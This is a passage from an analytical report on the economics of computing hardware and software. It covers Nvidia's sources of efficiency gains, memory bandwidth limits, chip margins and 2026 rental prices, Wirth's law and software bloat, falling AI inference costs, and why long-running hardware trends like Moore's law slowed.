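| Better manufacturing, from 28 nanometres to 4 | 3 | 1.6 | Yes, slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 | One-time in its present form |
| Two dies in place of one | 2 | 1.0 | Yes, but it takes twice the silicon |
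| All five | about 5,000 | 12.2 | |

Shorter numbers helped most because the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. But they reduce accuracy, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format recovers much of the lost accuracy by giving each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average length to 4.5 bits. It also clips rare extreme values so that the 16 available values cover the range where most numbers lie.

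In a Singapore lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said number formats could use "quite a bit less than four bits". But only two halvings separate 4 bits from 1. The step from 8 bits to 4 contributed a factor of two to his total, so at that rate two more halvings would give a factor of four, compared with 32 so far.

Better instructions can now save little more energy. In Dally's comparison, which uses an older process, fetching and decoding one instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules and the 16-bit multiply-add itself takes 1.5, for a total of 31.5. One instruction on Nvidia's Tensor Cores does 64 multiply-adds, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, or 2.2 per multiply-add. That is a 14-fold saving, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. Overhead is now about 11 percent of the energy used, so removing all of it would let a chip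 do at most 12 percent more work per joule.

Skipping zeros works only if programmers first set at least two of every four neighbouring weights (the numbers a neural network learns) to zero, then retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy. Dally spent years on hardware that accepted zeros in any position, but it failed because it disrupted the regular flow of numbers through the multipliers. Del Sozzo and colleagues report the gain from skipping zeros separately because it depends on the data.

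Manufacturing contributed a factor of three in 12 years, a doubling every 7.6 years. Dally measured this contribution by performance per watt and noted that the process names, 28 and 4 nanometres, would suggest a factor of seven.

The mix of gains has changed quickly. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) reported an earlier version of the breakdown, Dally's account of the decade that ended with the H100. It split a thousandfold gain into factors of 16 from number formats, 12.5 from instructions, 2.5 from manufacturing and 2 from skipping zeros. By comparison with the later breakdown, between the H100 and the B200 number formats and the second die each contributed a factor of two and manufacturing a factor of 1.2, while instructions and skipping zeros contributed no further gain.

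### The memory bottleneck

A chip can use its full arithmetic speed only if memory delivers numbers fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed grew 32.5 percent a year faster than memory bandwidth. At that rate, after ten years a chip must do about 17 times as much arithmetic on each byte to run at full speed.

When a language model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens (words or pieces of words) together and use each weight many times. When it writes, it produces one token at a time and has to go through all its weights for each one.

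Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes of a B200's memory. The memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, so the chip can read all the weights 80 times a second, generating one token each time. At 4 bits each, 100 gigabytes holds 200 billion weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. The chip therefore does 80 × 400 billion = 3.2 × 10¹³ operations a second. It is rated at 10¹⁶ operations a second without skipping zeros, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

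Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since one pass through the weights can then produce a token for each of them. In this example, they would need about 300 users to keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy. Each user's answer arrives more slowly, and each conversation needs its own working data in memory. Models that use only some of their weights for each token also read less data from memory.

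The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth matters even more per dollar. At growth of 41 percent a year, a dollar buys 31 times as much FP16 arithmetic after ten years, while at 7.8 percent it buys 2.1 times as much bandwidth. A job that initially spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory would then take 0.5 / 31 + 0.5 / 2.1 = 0.25 of the original time on a dollar's worth of hardware. Its cost would halve every five years, rather than every two as the cost of arithmetic alone would.

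That calculation assumes a fixed job, whereas programmers usually choose models and batch sizes that suit the chips they have. But Dally said in the lecture that faster responses need both high memory bandwidth and very quick communication between chips. He wants chips that give a single user 2,500 to 5,000 tokens a second, compared with about 250 on Blackwell.

### How far specialisation can go

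Specialisation shifts a chip's area and energy to the chosen task. Once little is left to shift, the chip improves only as fast as its transistors, like any other chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore describe specialisation as a way to keep improving "at least temporarily".

Nvidia has already cut its FP64 circuits so much that AMD's MI355X does 63 times as many FP64 operations per second as Nvidia's B300, so little FP64 area can be left to convert. Nvidia's Rubin does 4.1 times as many FP16 operations per second as the H100 but has 4.2 times as many transistors. FP16 performance per transistor has therefore not improved in four years, though 8-bit performance per transistor has roughly doubled.

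Designers who build a particular method into a chip also risk that new models won't use it. Dally gave the example of DeepSeek's V3 model, which used a new way to compute attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. A chip with the old method built into its circuits would have run V3 badly. He prefers instructions for matrix multiplication because nearly every model needs it.

Neil Thompson, who worked on the Nvidia study, and Svenja Spanuth argued in 2021 that a specialised chip pays for itself only if enough buyers share its design cost, so large markets move to faster hardware while smaller ones stay on general processors that improve slowly. Scientists who need FP64 are already in that position.

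Dally is more optimistic. He concedes that "some of the easy things have been mined" but expects several more doublings from shorter numbers, better use of zeros and less data movement. In his 2024 slides, he estimated that these sources could still improve hardware efficiency tenfold, or by 3.3 doublings. That is far below the 1,250-fold gain he reported for the previous 12 years.

### How much of the price is profit

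Nvidia earns a large margin on its chips, so computing would become cheaper if that margin shrank, even without better engineering. Epoch AI's cost estimate implies a gross margin of around 80 percent on each B200. Nvidia's overall gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

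Since price = production cost / (1 − margin), cutting the margin from m to n multiplies performance per dollar by (1 − n) / (1 − m).

| Nvidia's gross margin | Price, today = 1 | Performance per dollar, today = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 74.8% (today) | 1 | 1 |
| 66.4% (TSMC's margin) | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 4.0 |

Cutting margins to 50 percent would give buyers one extra doubling of computing per dollar, equal to about two years of progress at the recent rate. Even selling at cost would give only two doublings, so falling margins are another one-time gain.

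Google already avoids most of Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on a TPU v6e buys 5.88 times as much computing as a dollar spent on an H100, compared with 2.33 times for the GB300. But the TPU's price leaves out the designer's profit. Removing a 75 percent margin from the GB300's price would raise its figure to about 9, or to 6 if the chip is scored in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's advantage therefore seems to come from paying less profit, and there is little sign that its chip costs less to make for the same amount of computing.

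Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI prices in the same way, scores 4.38. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, who will presumably pay a margin too. Those prices will be the best evidence of how far competition can lower Nvidia's prices. In 2025, AMD's best chip was already 12 percent faster than Nvidia's in FP16, but Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia's software keeps customers from switching.

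Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings*. The expected drop comes from the cost of starting production of new systems, so buyers won't benefit.

### Chip and rental prices in 2026

Computing became more expensive for many buyers in 2026. Epoch AI's series misses this increase because it stops at the end of 2025 and mostly assigns each chip a single price. Rental prices are easier to track, though sources differ on how much they rose.

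| Chip | Ornn Data's index, January to October | Silicon Data's hourly rate, January to August | Nebius's hourly list price, before and after 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | +35% | just under $2 to nearly $3 | $3.85 to $4.50 |
| H200 | +160% | | $4.50 to $5.40 |
| B200 | +120% | just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 | $7.15 to $8.50 |
| B300 | | | $7.85 to $9.50 |

The B200's rent rose by more than 100 percent or by less than 20 percent, depending on the index and the month. The Ornn figures come from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and Silicon Data's come from 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Nebius, which rents out AI chips, told its customers of the new prices in a message reported by Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rents fell about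 23 percent below their January level before starting to recover in the spring.

All the sources agree that H100 rents rose, although rents on a four-year-old chip should normally fall as better ones arrive. If they rose by half, as Silicon Data's figures suggest, a dollar of rent bought a third less computing on the same chip.

Newer chips give renters little more 8-bit computing per dollar. At Nebius's October prices, a B300 costs 2.1 times as much per hour as an H100 and is 2.3 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so it performs 9 percent more 8-bit operations per dollar. The B300 also has more memory and is far faster in 4-bit arithmetic, and customers evidently pay for that.

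Small buyers of hardware have fared worse. The server maker eRacks (2026) published purchasing records showing that the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 rose from $8,565 at launch to $16,000 in under 18 months, which cut the card's performance per dollar by almost half. eRacks was using the figures to persuade customers to buy soon, but the prices are easy to check.

Memory costs may push up prices for large buyers too. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. If the memory in a B200 doubled in price, the chip would cost about $9,600 to make instead of $6,400. At a selling price of $35,000, Nvidia's margin on it would fall from 82 to 73 percent. To keep the old margin, Nvidia would have to charge about $52,500.

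## Wirth's law: how software uses up hardware gains

Wirth's law is the claim that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. Data from Windows support a weaker version, in which software used up hardware gains about as fast as they arrived, and much of the extra computing work benefited users. By contrast, the price of getting a given benchmark score from an AI model has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year.

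### Wirth's complaint

Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the Pascal language, complained mostly about memory. Around 1970 a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes and a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, in 32 kilobytes. By 1995 program editors needed 100 times as much memory, although they still only inserted, deleted and moved text. Wirth thought such software would be unusable if hardware had not become a thousand times faster.

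These figures measure program size, but Wirth's law is about speed. A program that grows 100-fold in 25 years doubles in size every 3.8 years, while Intel's processors, by Wirth's own count, became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, doubling every 1.8 years. A program can also grow 100-fold without running 100 times as many instructions per keystroke, because most of its code isn't running at any moment.

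Wirth mainly blamed time pressure. The first product on the market usually beat a better one that came later, so programmers patched old designs instead of simplifying them. Vendors also accepted almost any feature users asked for and sold each program as a single block, so every customer paid for all the features but used only a few.

To show that leaner software was possible, Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht wrote a complete operating system called Oberon between 1986 and 1989. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. But they saved some space by leaving out graphics and icons, which most users wanted. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024) criticizes software bloat with the extreme example of 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs, which are about 1,750 times the size of Oberon's core.

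Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, took a more cheerful view of software's growth. He called software a gas because it expands until the hardware limits it. He found that the code of Windows NT doubled every 866 days and that of web browsers every 216 days. He thought this growth made Moore's law possible by giving people a reason to buy new computers.

According to the computer scientist David May, software efficiency halves every 18 months, which cancels Moore's law. But if hardware speed doubled every two years, Moore's 1975 pace, then after ten years hardware would be 2⁵ = 32 times as fast while programs would need 2^(10/1.5) ≈ 102 times as many operations, so every task would take about three times as long.

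### What counts as bloat

Bloat is work a computer does that doesn't benefit the user. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) defines it more broadly, as the tendency of software to use exponentially more resources for linear gains. That definition also covers improvements that users want but that take a lot of computing resources.

James Larus, then at Microsoft, tried to work out what had used up three decades of hardware gains. One of his examples, in the later magazine version of *Spending Moore's Dividend*, is the part of Windows that sends pages to a printer. Its design had changed little since Windows 95, so it should have run about 50 times as fast on newer processors. It did not, and Oliver Foehr, a Microsoft developer, estimated why.

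| Change since Windows 95 | Effect | What the user got |
|---|---|---|
| New code, mainly for security and notifications | 1.5 to 4 times slower | safer printing, status messages |
| Printer drivers that do more | 2 times slower | managed colour, better text and graphics |
| Sharper pages in full colour | 96 times as much image data | better-looking pages |
| Memory that sped up less than processors | not estimated | nothing |

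The new code and drivers together account for a factor of 3 to 8. The image data grew by more than the processor's 50-fold gain, so printing would have slowed even without the other changes if all the work had grown with the image. Hardly any of this extra work is bloat by the narrow definition.

Some safety features slow programs only slightly. In Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft, checking that programs stay within their own data added about 4.5 percent to running time. Graphics can have a much larger effect. Larus found that a C++ program took 20.7 times as much computing to show the words "Hello World" in a pop-up window as to print them as plain text. Switching to C#, a newer language that prevents many common errors, had a smaller effect, multiplying the computing by 1.5 for the plain version and 2.2 for the window. C# used about five times as much memory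 as C in the same kind of test, but it makes programs quicker to write.

A sample business application from IBM comes closer to pure waste. It made 268 calls to smaller routines and created 70 objects in memory to convert a date from one format to another. The user gained nothing from this extra work, but the programmers could assemble the application from general-purpose parts instead of writing a converter.

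This kind of waste compounds. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* describes reduction, in which programmers solve a new problem by adapting code written for another. Someone who needs to recognise a spoken yes or no might adapt a program that recognises thousands of words. If each reduction is 80 percent as efficient as a custom solution, twenty in a row leave 0.8²⁰, or about 1.15 percent, of the efficiency. That is a loss of about 87-fold, which MIT CSAIL rounds to 100.

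Large language models make it easy to use far more computation than a task needs. For sorting messages into wanted and unwanted, a model that uses 200 billion weights for each token does 2,000 times as many operations per token as a model with 100 million weights trained only for that task. Many companies will still pick the large model because it needs no training for the job.

### How much of the gain Windows used up

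Lines of code are a poor guide to how much computing a program needs. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, reports that the Windows source code quadrupled between Windows 3.1 and Windows 95 but then grew far more slowly than Moore's law. Vista had only 46 percent more lines than Windows XP, released about five years earlier, a rate that would double the code roughly every nine years.

The hardware needed to run Windows grew much faster. The processor speed and memory that Microsoft recommended rose about as fast as transistor counts, and the recommended disk space rose faster. Larus suggests that developers kept pushing the requirements up while the marketing department held them down to keep more customers. His data fit Myhrvold's version better than Wirth's, because processor requirements kept pace with the hardware but did not overtake it.

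Programs that changed little got most of the benefit of faster hardware. Over about a decade, the best single-processor score on the SPEC integer tests, a standard set of programs, rose 52-fold, close to the 57-fold rise that doubling every two years would have given. So software did not have to use up the gains. It did so mostly because developers kept adding to it.

Compilers contributed little to those scores. Better compilers double a program's speed every 18 years, a gain of about 4 percent a year, according to a rule of thumb called Proebsting's law.

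Software also wasted hardware in another way once chipmakers began adding cores. A program written as a single sequence of steps can use only one core, so it leaves most of the chip idle even if it needs no more operations than before.

### A multiplication 60,000 times faster

The best-known measure of how much speed programmers leave unused comes from *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues. They multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers) with a few lines of Python, a popular language that is easy to write but slow to run, then improved the program in stages. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting it in C made it 47 times as fast, and all the changes together made it 62,806 times as fast.

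Their co-author Schardl shows a similar exercise stage by stage in MIT course slides. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so the program must do about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The last row of the table combines the remaining stages.

| Version | Running time | Gain over the previous version | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 seconds (nearly six hours) | | |
| Java | 2,387 seconds | 8.8-fold | 3.1 |
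| C | 1,156 seconds | 2.1-fold | 1.0 |
| C with the loops reordered | 178 seconds | 6.5-fold | 2.7 |
| The same, with compiler optimisation switched on | 55 seconds | 3.3-fold | 1.7 |
| Parallel and processor-specific code | 0.4 seconds | 138-fold | 7.1 |

*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) reports a total speedup of 53,292 times, or 15.7 doublings. Hardware would need 31 years to provide that at Moore's 1975 pace of one doubling every two years.

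Standard Python interprets a program step by step as it runs, which wastes time when the same simple step repeats billions of times. Java and C translate the program into machine instructions, and C does this before the program starts. Reordering the loops leaves the arithmetic unchanged but uses memory better. The computer stores a matrix row by row and fetches neighbouring numbers together in blocks, so a program that reads down a column uses only one number from each block it fetches. With a better loop order, it uses every number in the block. Reordering and compiler optimisation together took a few minutes' work and made the program 21 times as fast.

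The largest gain came from using parts of the chip that the earlier versions left idle. The program divided the loops among the processor's cores and used vector instructions, which do the same calculation on several numbers at once. Some of the final code works only on particular Intel processors. Even with these changes, the program ran at about 42 percent of the chip's peak speed.

The example exaggerates what most software could gain. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from the developers of PyPy, a faster version of Python, says Python is "completely unsuited for" the task. Few programmers would multiply matrices in plain Python, because ready-made libraries do it well. In a quick test in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, plain Python took over two minutes to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, while one call to the NumPy library took 0.04 seconds, more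 than 3,000 times faster.

Most programs also do many other things. If matrix multiplication takes half of a program's running time, speeding it up 60,000-fold only doubles the speed of the whole program. Leiserson said on a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances that most applications won't gain as much as the matrix example did. But he also described a recent graduate who made a company's system ten times slower by adding a feature, and mistakes like that are probably easy to fix.

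### Why slow software often made sense

Programmers had good reasons to accept slow code. In his lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) lists properties that matter more than speed, including correctness, reliability and ease of maintenance. He calls performance "the currency of computing" because programmers can give some of it up to get these properties.

Whether tuning pays depends on how long the program will run:

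saving = machine hours × cost per hour × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour takes a 40-hour week to double a program's speed, for a total of $4,000. On a machine that costs $3 an hour, the faster program saves $1.50 for every hour the old one would have run, so the work pays for itself after 2,667 hours, or about 16 weeks of continuous use. A company that runs the program on 1,000 machines recovers the cost in under three hours. MIT CSAIL quotes Thompson as saying that small improvements can save Google and Amazon large sums.

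The calculation is different for software that runs on customers' own computers. The vendor pays the programmer, while the customers pay for the electricity and eventually a new laptop, and lose time waiting. Slow code can therefore be rational for the vendor but wasteful overall. Wirth's objection is strongest here, since he thought customers couldn't judge what they were paying for.

Software can also improve faster than hardware when someone finds a better algorithm, or method for solving a problem. To sort a million names by comparing every pair, a computer needs about 500 billion comparisons. If it sorts small groups and merges them repeatedly, it needs about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. At Moore's 1975 pace, hardware would take 29 years to match that gain. For a thousand names, the gain is only about 50-fold.

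Mytton notes that Leiserson and colleagues think gains from algorithms can match those from hardware. But these gains come in jumps. Sorting by comparison is already near its mathematical limit, so nobody will find another 25,000-fold gain there. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from software, algorithms and chip design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns, which makes them hard to use in a forecast even if the total turns out to be large.

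### The price of an AI benchmark score

AI models are an exception to Wirth's law if the quality of their answers is held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an answer may not be cheaper even if each token is.

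They then fitted the equation

log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × time

in which β₂ gives the yearly change in price for the same score. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond and for competition mathematics, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. Over all models, including those that were a poor buy, it fell a little over half as fast.

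To separate the effect of better software from other causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found that better algorithms cut the price about 3-fold a year. Hardware gains of roughly 1.4-fold a year would bring the total to 4.2-fold, and thinner profit margins could account for most of the remaining decline.

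This "algorithmic" gain comes partly from better training data and from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. Distillation uses more computing in training so that the model needs less in use, so part of the gain only moves computing from use to training. A small model that matches an older one on science questions may also be worse at other things.

The price fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, but 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. The easy savings seem to come soon after a level of quality is first reached, which is a reason to doubt that the price of any one level can keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year for long.

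But the cost of using the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond coincided with higher spending per test. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of puzzles. So software is expanding here too, like the gas Myhrvold described. Many users pay more for better answers, although they could get answers as good as last year's for a fraction of the price.

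### What coding agents could change

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, change the cost of programming, which was the main reason for leaving code slow. If an agent could do the $4,000 tuning job for $100, the job would pay off after 67 machine hours instead of 2,667. Agents should be good at tuning because they can time each version and check that its output matches the original's.

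Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence that agents' work is getting cheaper. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the price of reaching a given score fell about as fast as on the other tests. But that estimate is much less certain, because it is based on only 21 data points from 19 models.

Agents could also add to the bloat. They make both tuning and new features cheaper, and a company that sells software earns more from features. Agents trained mostly on human code will probably reuse the same general-purpose libraries, which adds layers of code that convert one problem into another. Many of the programs they write will run too briefly to justify even $100 of tuning.

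Agents may change the choice of programming language more. People moved to slower languages mainly because these were easier to write, and that matters less when an agent writes the code. But Wirth criticised C because its compiler can't reliably catch errors in how programs handle data, and an agent's mistakes in C would be just as dangerous as a person's. The checks in Singularity added little overhead, which suggests that agents should write in fast languages that keep such checks.

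Large operators will likely use agents to tune the programs that fill their data centres, because they pay for the machines. Desktop and phone software will probably keep growing, because its makers don't pay for the devices it runs on.

### What removing bloat could add to supply

Bloat does not change how many chips factories make or how much power they need. It lowers what the chips accomplish:

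tasks per second = peak operations per second × share of peak reached / operations per task

Software that needs twice as many operations per task halves the number of tasks the same hardware can complete, as losing half the chips would. But demanding software also indirectly increases the supply of computing. The National Academies' report notes that new applications may hardly run on a system a tenth as fast, which encourages people to replace their computers every three to five years. Those purchases help pay for new chip factories, as Myhrvold said.

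Removing bloat therefore works like a one-time gain in hardware. If operators could make all their ordinary software ten times as efficient, they would gain 3.3 doublings, equal to less than seven years of growth at Moore's 1975 pace. Once the bloat was gone, any further growth would have to come from better algorithms or better chips.

There is less speed to gain from better software in the code that matters most for AI. Training and running large models is mostly matrix multiplication, and specialists have already tuned that code. Clusters of accelerators already reach about half their theoretical speed, so perfect use of the hardware would only about double their actual speed. A 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms exceeds that in eight months, but it comes from changing the models, and nobody knows the minimum number of operations a given answer needs.

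## Why the laws held for decades and why they slowed at different times

The laws held because better and cheaper hardware kept attracting the money that paid for the next improvement. They slowed at different times because each relied on a different physical quantity.

| Quantity | Rate in its best years | Rate now | What limits it | What replaced the old gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | doubled every 2 to 3 years | doubles every 10 years | leakage in short channels, tiny transistors that no longer match | new transistor shapes, power from the back, bigger packages |
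| Cost per transistor | halved every 1.5 to 3 years | flat or rising | wafer prices that rise faster than density | smaller dies, chips that do more with each transistor |
| Energy efficiency | doubled every 1.6 years | doubles every 2 to 3 years | a supply voltage stuck near 0.7 volts | circuits built for AI, shorter numbers |
| Disk density | doubled every 1.5 years | doubles every 8.5 years | small magnetic grains that lose their data | more disks per drive, writing with heat |
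| DRAM cost per byte | halved every 1.5 to 2 years | flat until the shortage | capacitors that are hard to etch | nothing yet |
| Computing per dollar | doubled every year | doubled every 2 years for AI chips, up to 2025 | slow memory, few bits left to cut | specialised chips |
| Cost of a chip factory | doubled every 4 years | doubles every 6 to 7 years | what customers will pay | foundries that pool orders, AI spending |

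Growth in energy efficiency slowed around 2005 and growth in disk density around 2010. The costs of transistors and DRAM stopped falling soon afterwards. Growth in transistor density kept its pace longest. Wirth's law is left out here because it compares software with hardware and has no rate of its own.

### Learning by making

Theodore Wright, who studied airplane production, proposed in 1936 that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. As a formula,

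cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where B is the cost of the first unit and w sets how fast costs fall. With w = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, since 2^(−0.32) = 0.80. The usual explanation is that companies learn by making things. Chip factories fit it well, because their yields rise with experience.

Wright's law is hard to tell apart from a steady yearly decline in cost. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g and cost falls at a constant rate m, Wright's law follows automatically, with exponent w = m / g. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, which ranged from beer to transistors.

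Wright's law can be tested when costs stall while production continues. Transistors are such a case if, as Milind Shah of Google reported, their cost has been flat since the 28-nanometre node of about 2011. Suppose that until then yearly output doubled every year and a half while cost halved every three years, which gives w = 0.5. The total made by 2011 would equal about 2.2 years of output at the 2011 rate. Even if output had stayed at that rate, fifteen more years would have multiplied the total by (2.2 + 15) / 2.2 = 7.8, and under Wright's law the cost should have fallen by 64 percent. DRAM's cost per byte stalled too, so experience alone can't have been enough to keep costs falling.

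Falling costs may also raise production, since a cheaper product sells more, and expected sales may lower costs by encouraging research (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*). The evidence that production itself lowers cost comes from outside computing. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of the Second World War in which extra demand lowered prices, although a simple exponential trend predicted those prices about as well as Wright's law did.

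### A forecast that became a target

Chipmakers also kept Moore's law going because they expected it to continue. IEEE Spectrum calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy", which companies worked to fulfil for fear of falling behind. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said it was "really about people's belief in the future", a remark that Hutcheson quotes in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*

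The forecast didn't have to be accurate to have this effect. The memory chip that completed Moore's trend line in 1975 was an unusual type that Intel later abandoned because it made too many errors. The Electrochemical Society notes that the largest memory in general use had less than half as many transistors, so the real pace from 1965 to 1975 was a doubling every 17 months. In its view, the law mattered because it gave companies a predictable business model.

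In 1993 the US Semiconductor Industry Association turned this expectation into a formal roadmap, which became international in 1998. It listed what each coming node would require, so that suppliers of machines and materials could have their products ready at the same time. HPCwire lists the goals that the last edition, dated 2015, set for each step of two to three years. TSMC's next full node falls far short of them.

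| Change from one node to the next | Roadmap goal | N2 to A14, 2.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circuit | down more than 50% | down 19% |
| Cost of a wafer | up less than 25% | up 50%, by press estimates |
| Cost of the same circuit | down 35 to 40% | up 22%, by press estimates |

A roadmap can't explain why the trends began. Moore's law had run for 28 years before chipmakers had one. Koomey's law had run for 65 years before Koomey and colleagues published it in 2011, so nobody could have aimed at it during that time. Disk makers also shared a roadmap, but they badly missed its goal of increasing density by 30 percent a year. A common plan probably helped chipmakers and their suppliers keep pace with one another, as long as engineers had an affordable next step to plan for.

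### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, worked out how much research Moore's law required. They defined

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

and calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. The spending came from 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment. They assumed that transistors per chip grew at a constant 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, the continuous rate that matches a doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

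The size of the decline depends on which research spending is counted. Under other definitions, the industry's research productivity fell between 8-fold and 26-fold. For Intel alone it fell 347-fold, but Intel was small in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version they published in 2020.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is an odd standard for researchers. The objection has some force. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistors on a chip by about 3 million, so each researcher in 2014 was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for computing supply, because forecasts depend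 on the growth rate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that economists also dispute the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find, partly because they disagree on how to measure research productivity.

If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level and research productivity had still fallen as it did, growth would have dropped to 35 / 18 = 1.9 percent a year by 2014, a doubling every 36 years. That estimate is too low, because Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so fast partly because research effort was growing so fast. Density now grows only about 7 percent a year. If the industry does at least as much research as in 2014, its research productivity has fallen roughly fivefold again, though the comparison is loose because Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per chip, not density. Unless AI takes over much of the research,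 restoring the old pace would take far more people than the industry has ever employed.

### One technology after another

Another explanation is that each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, and then a new one takes over. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends as many such S-curves added together.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found six waves in the density of Intel's processors and their forerunners from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, so density doubled about every 1.8 years during the rise and about every 2.7 years counting the pause.

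The explanation that new methods took over as old ones ran out fits more of the cases than the others do. Computing became cheaper on vacuum tubes, then on separate transistors, then on integrated circuits. Disk density stalled until drive makers adopted perpendicular recording. Nvidia's chips gained efficiency fastest while the company was introducing Tensor Cores. According to the last chip roadmap, as quoted by HPCwire, Moore's law survived because "where one method ended the next took over".

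But S-curves don't explain why the next technology should be ready on time. In disks it was late, and density rose slowly while drive makers struggled to get heat-assisted recording working. In chips, according to IEEE Spectrum, the industry expected EUV lithography as early as 2004, but the machines entered production fabs around 2018. Chipmakers filled the gap with multipatterning, which kept density rising but made each wafer take longer to print. The delay therefore mostly raised the cost of chips.

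### When one shrink stopped doing everything

The laws about chips used to depend on the same improvement. A classic node halved the area of a transistor, cut the energy of each switch by about two thirds and lowered the cost of each transistor by about 40 percent.

Gains in energy efficiency slowed first, when leakage stopped engineers from lowering the voltage. Reductions in the cost per transistor slowed next, and IEEE Spectrum's account of how chipmakers had kept the cost of a square centimetre of silicon nearly constant helps to explain when. Yields rose until there was little left to gain, and wafers stopped getting larger. Lithography machines cost 100 times as much in 2015 as in 1980, but they also worked 100 times as fast. Once multiple exposures slowed printing, chipmakers had little left to offset the higher price of machines.

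Density kept rising after that, but the benefits shrank. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites a finding by Davies and Sankaralingam that moving from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one speeds up transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, by at most 2.9 times. Three classic doublings would have given a speedup of 8 times. They also found that a specialised chip on the 12-nanometre process can run such models 2.5 times as fast as a general-purpose chip at 7 nanometres.

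Disks store data in magnetic grains and gain nothing directly from smaller transistors, yet in their best years they improved about as fast as transistors did. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that costs fell 39 percent a year for transistors, 36 percent for DRAM and 44 percent for disks, compared with about 10 percent for solar panels and less for most chemicals. The three rates are probably similar because people who buy faster processors also want more memory and storage. That shared demand could fund research into all three, but it couldn't make magnetic grains stable or DRAM capacitors easy to etch, so each technology slowed when its own physics became difficult.

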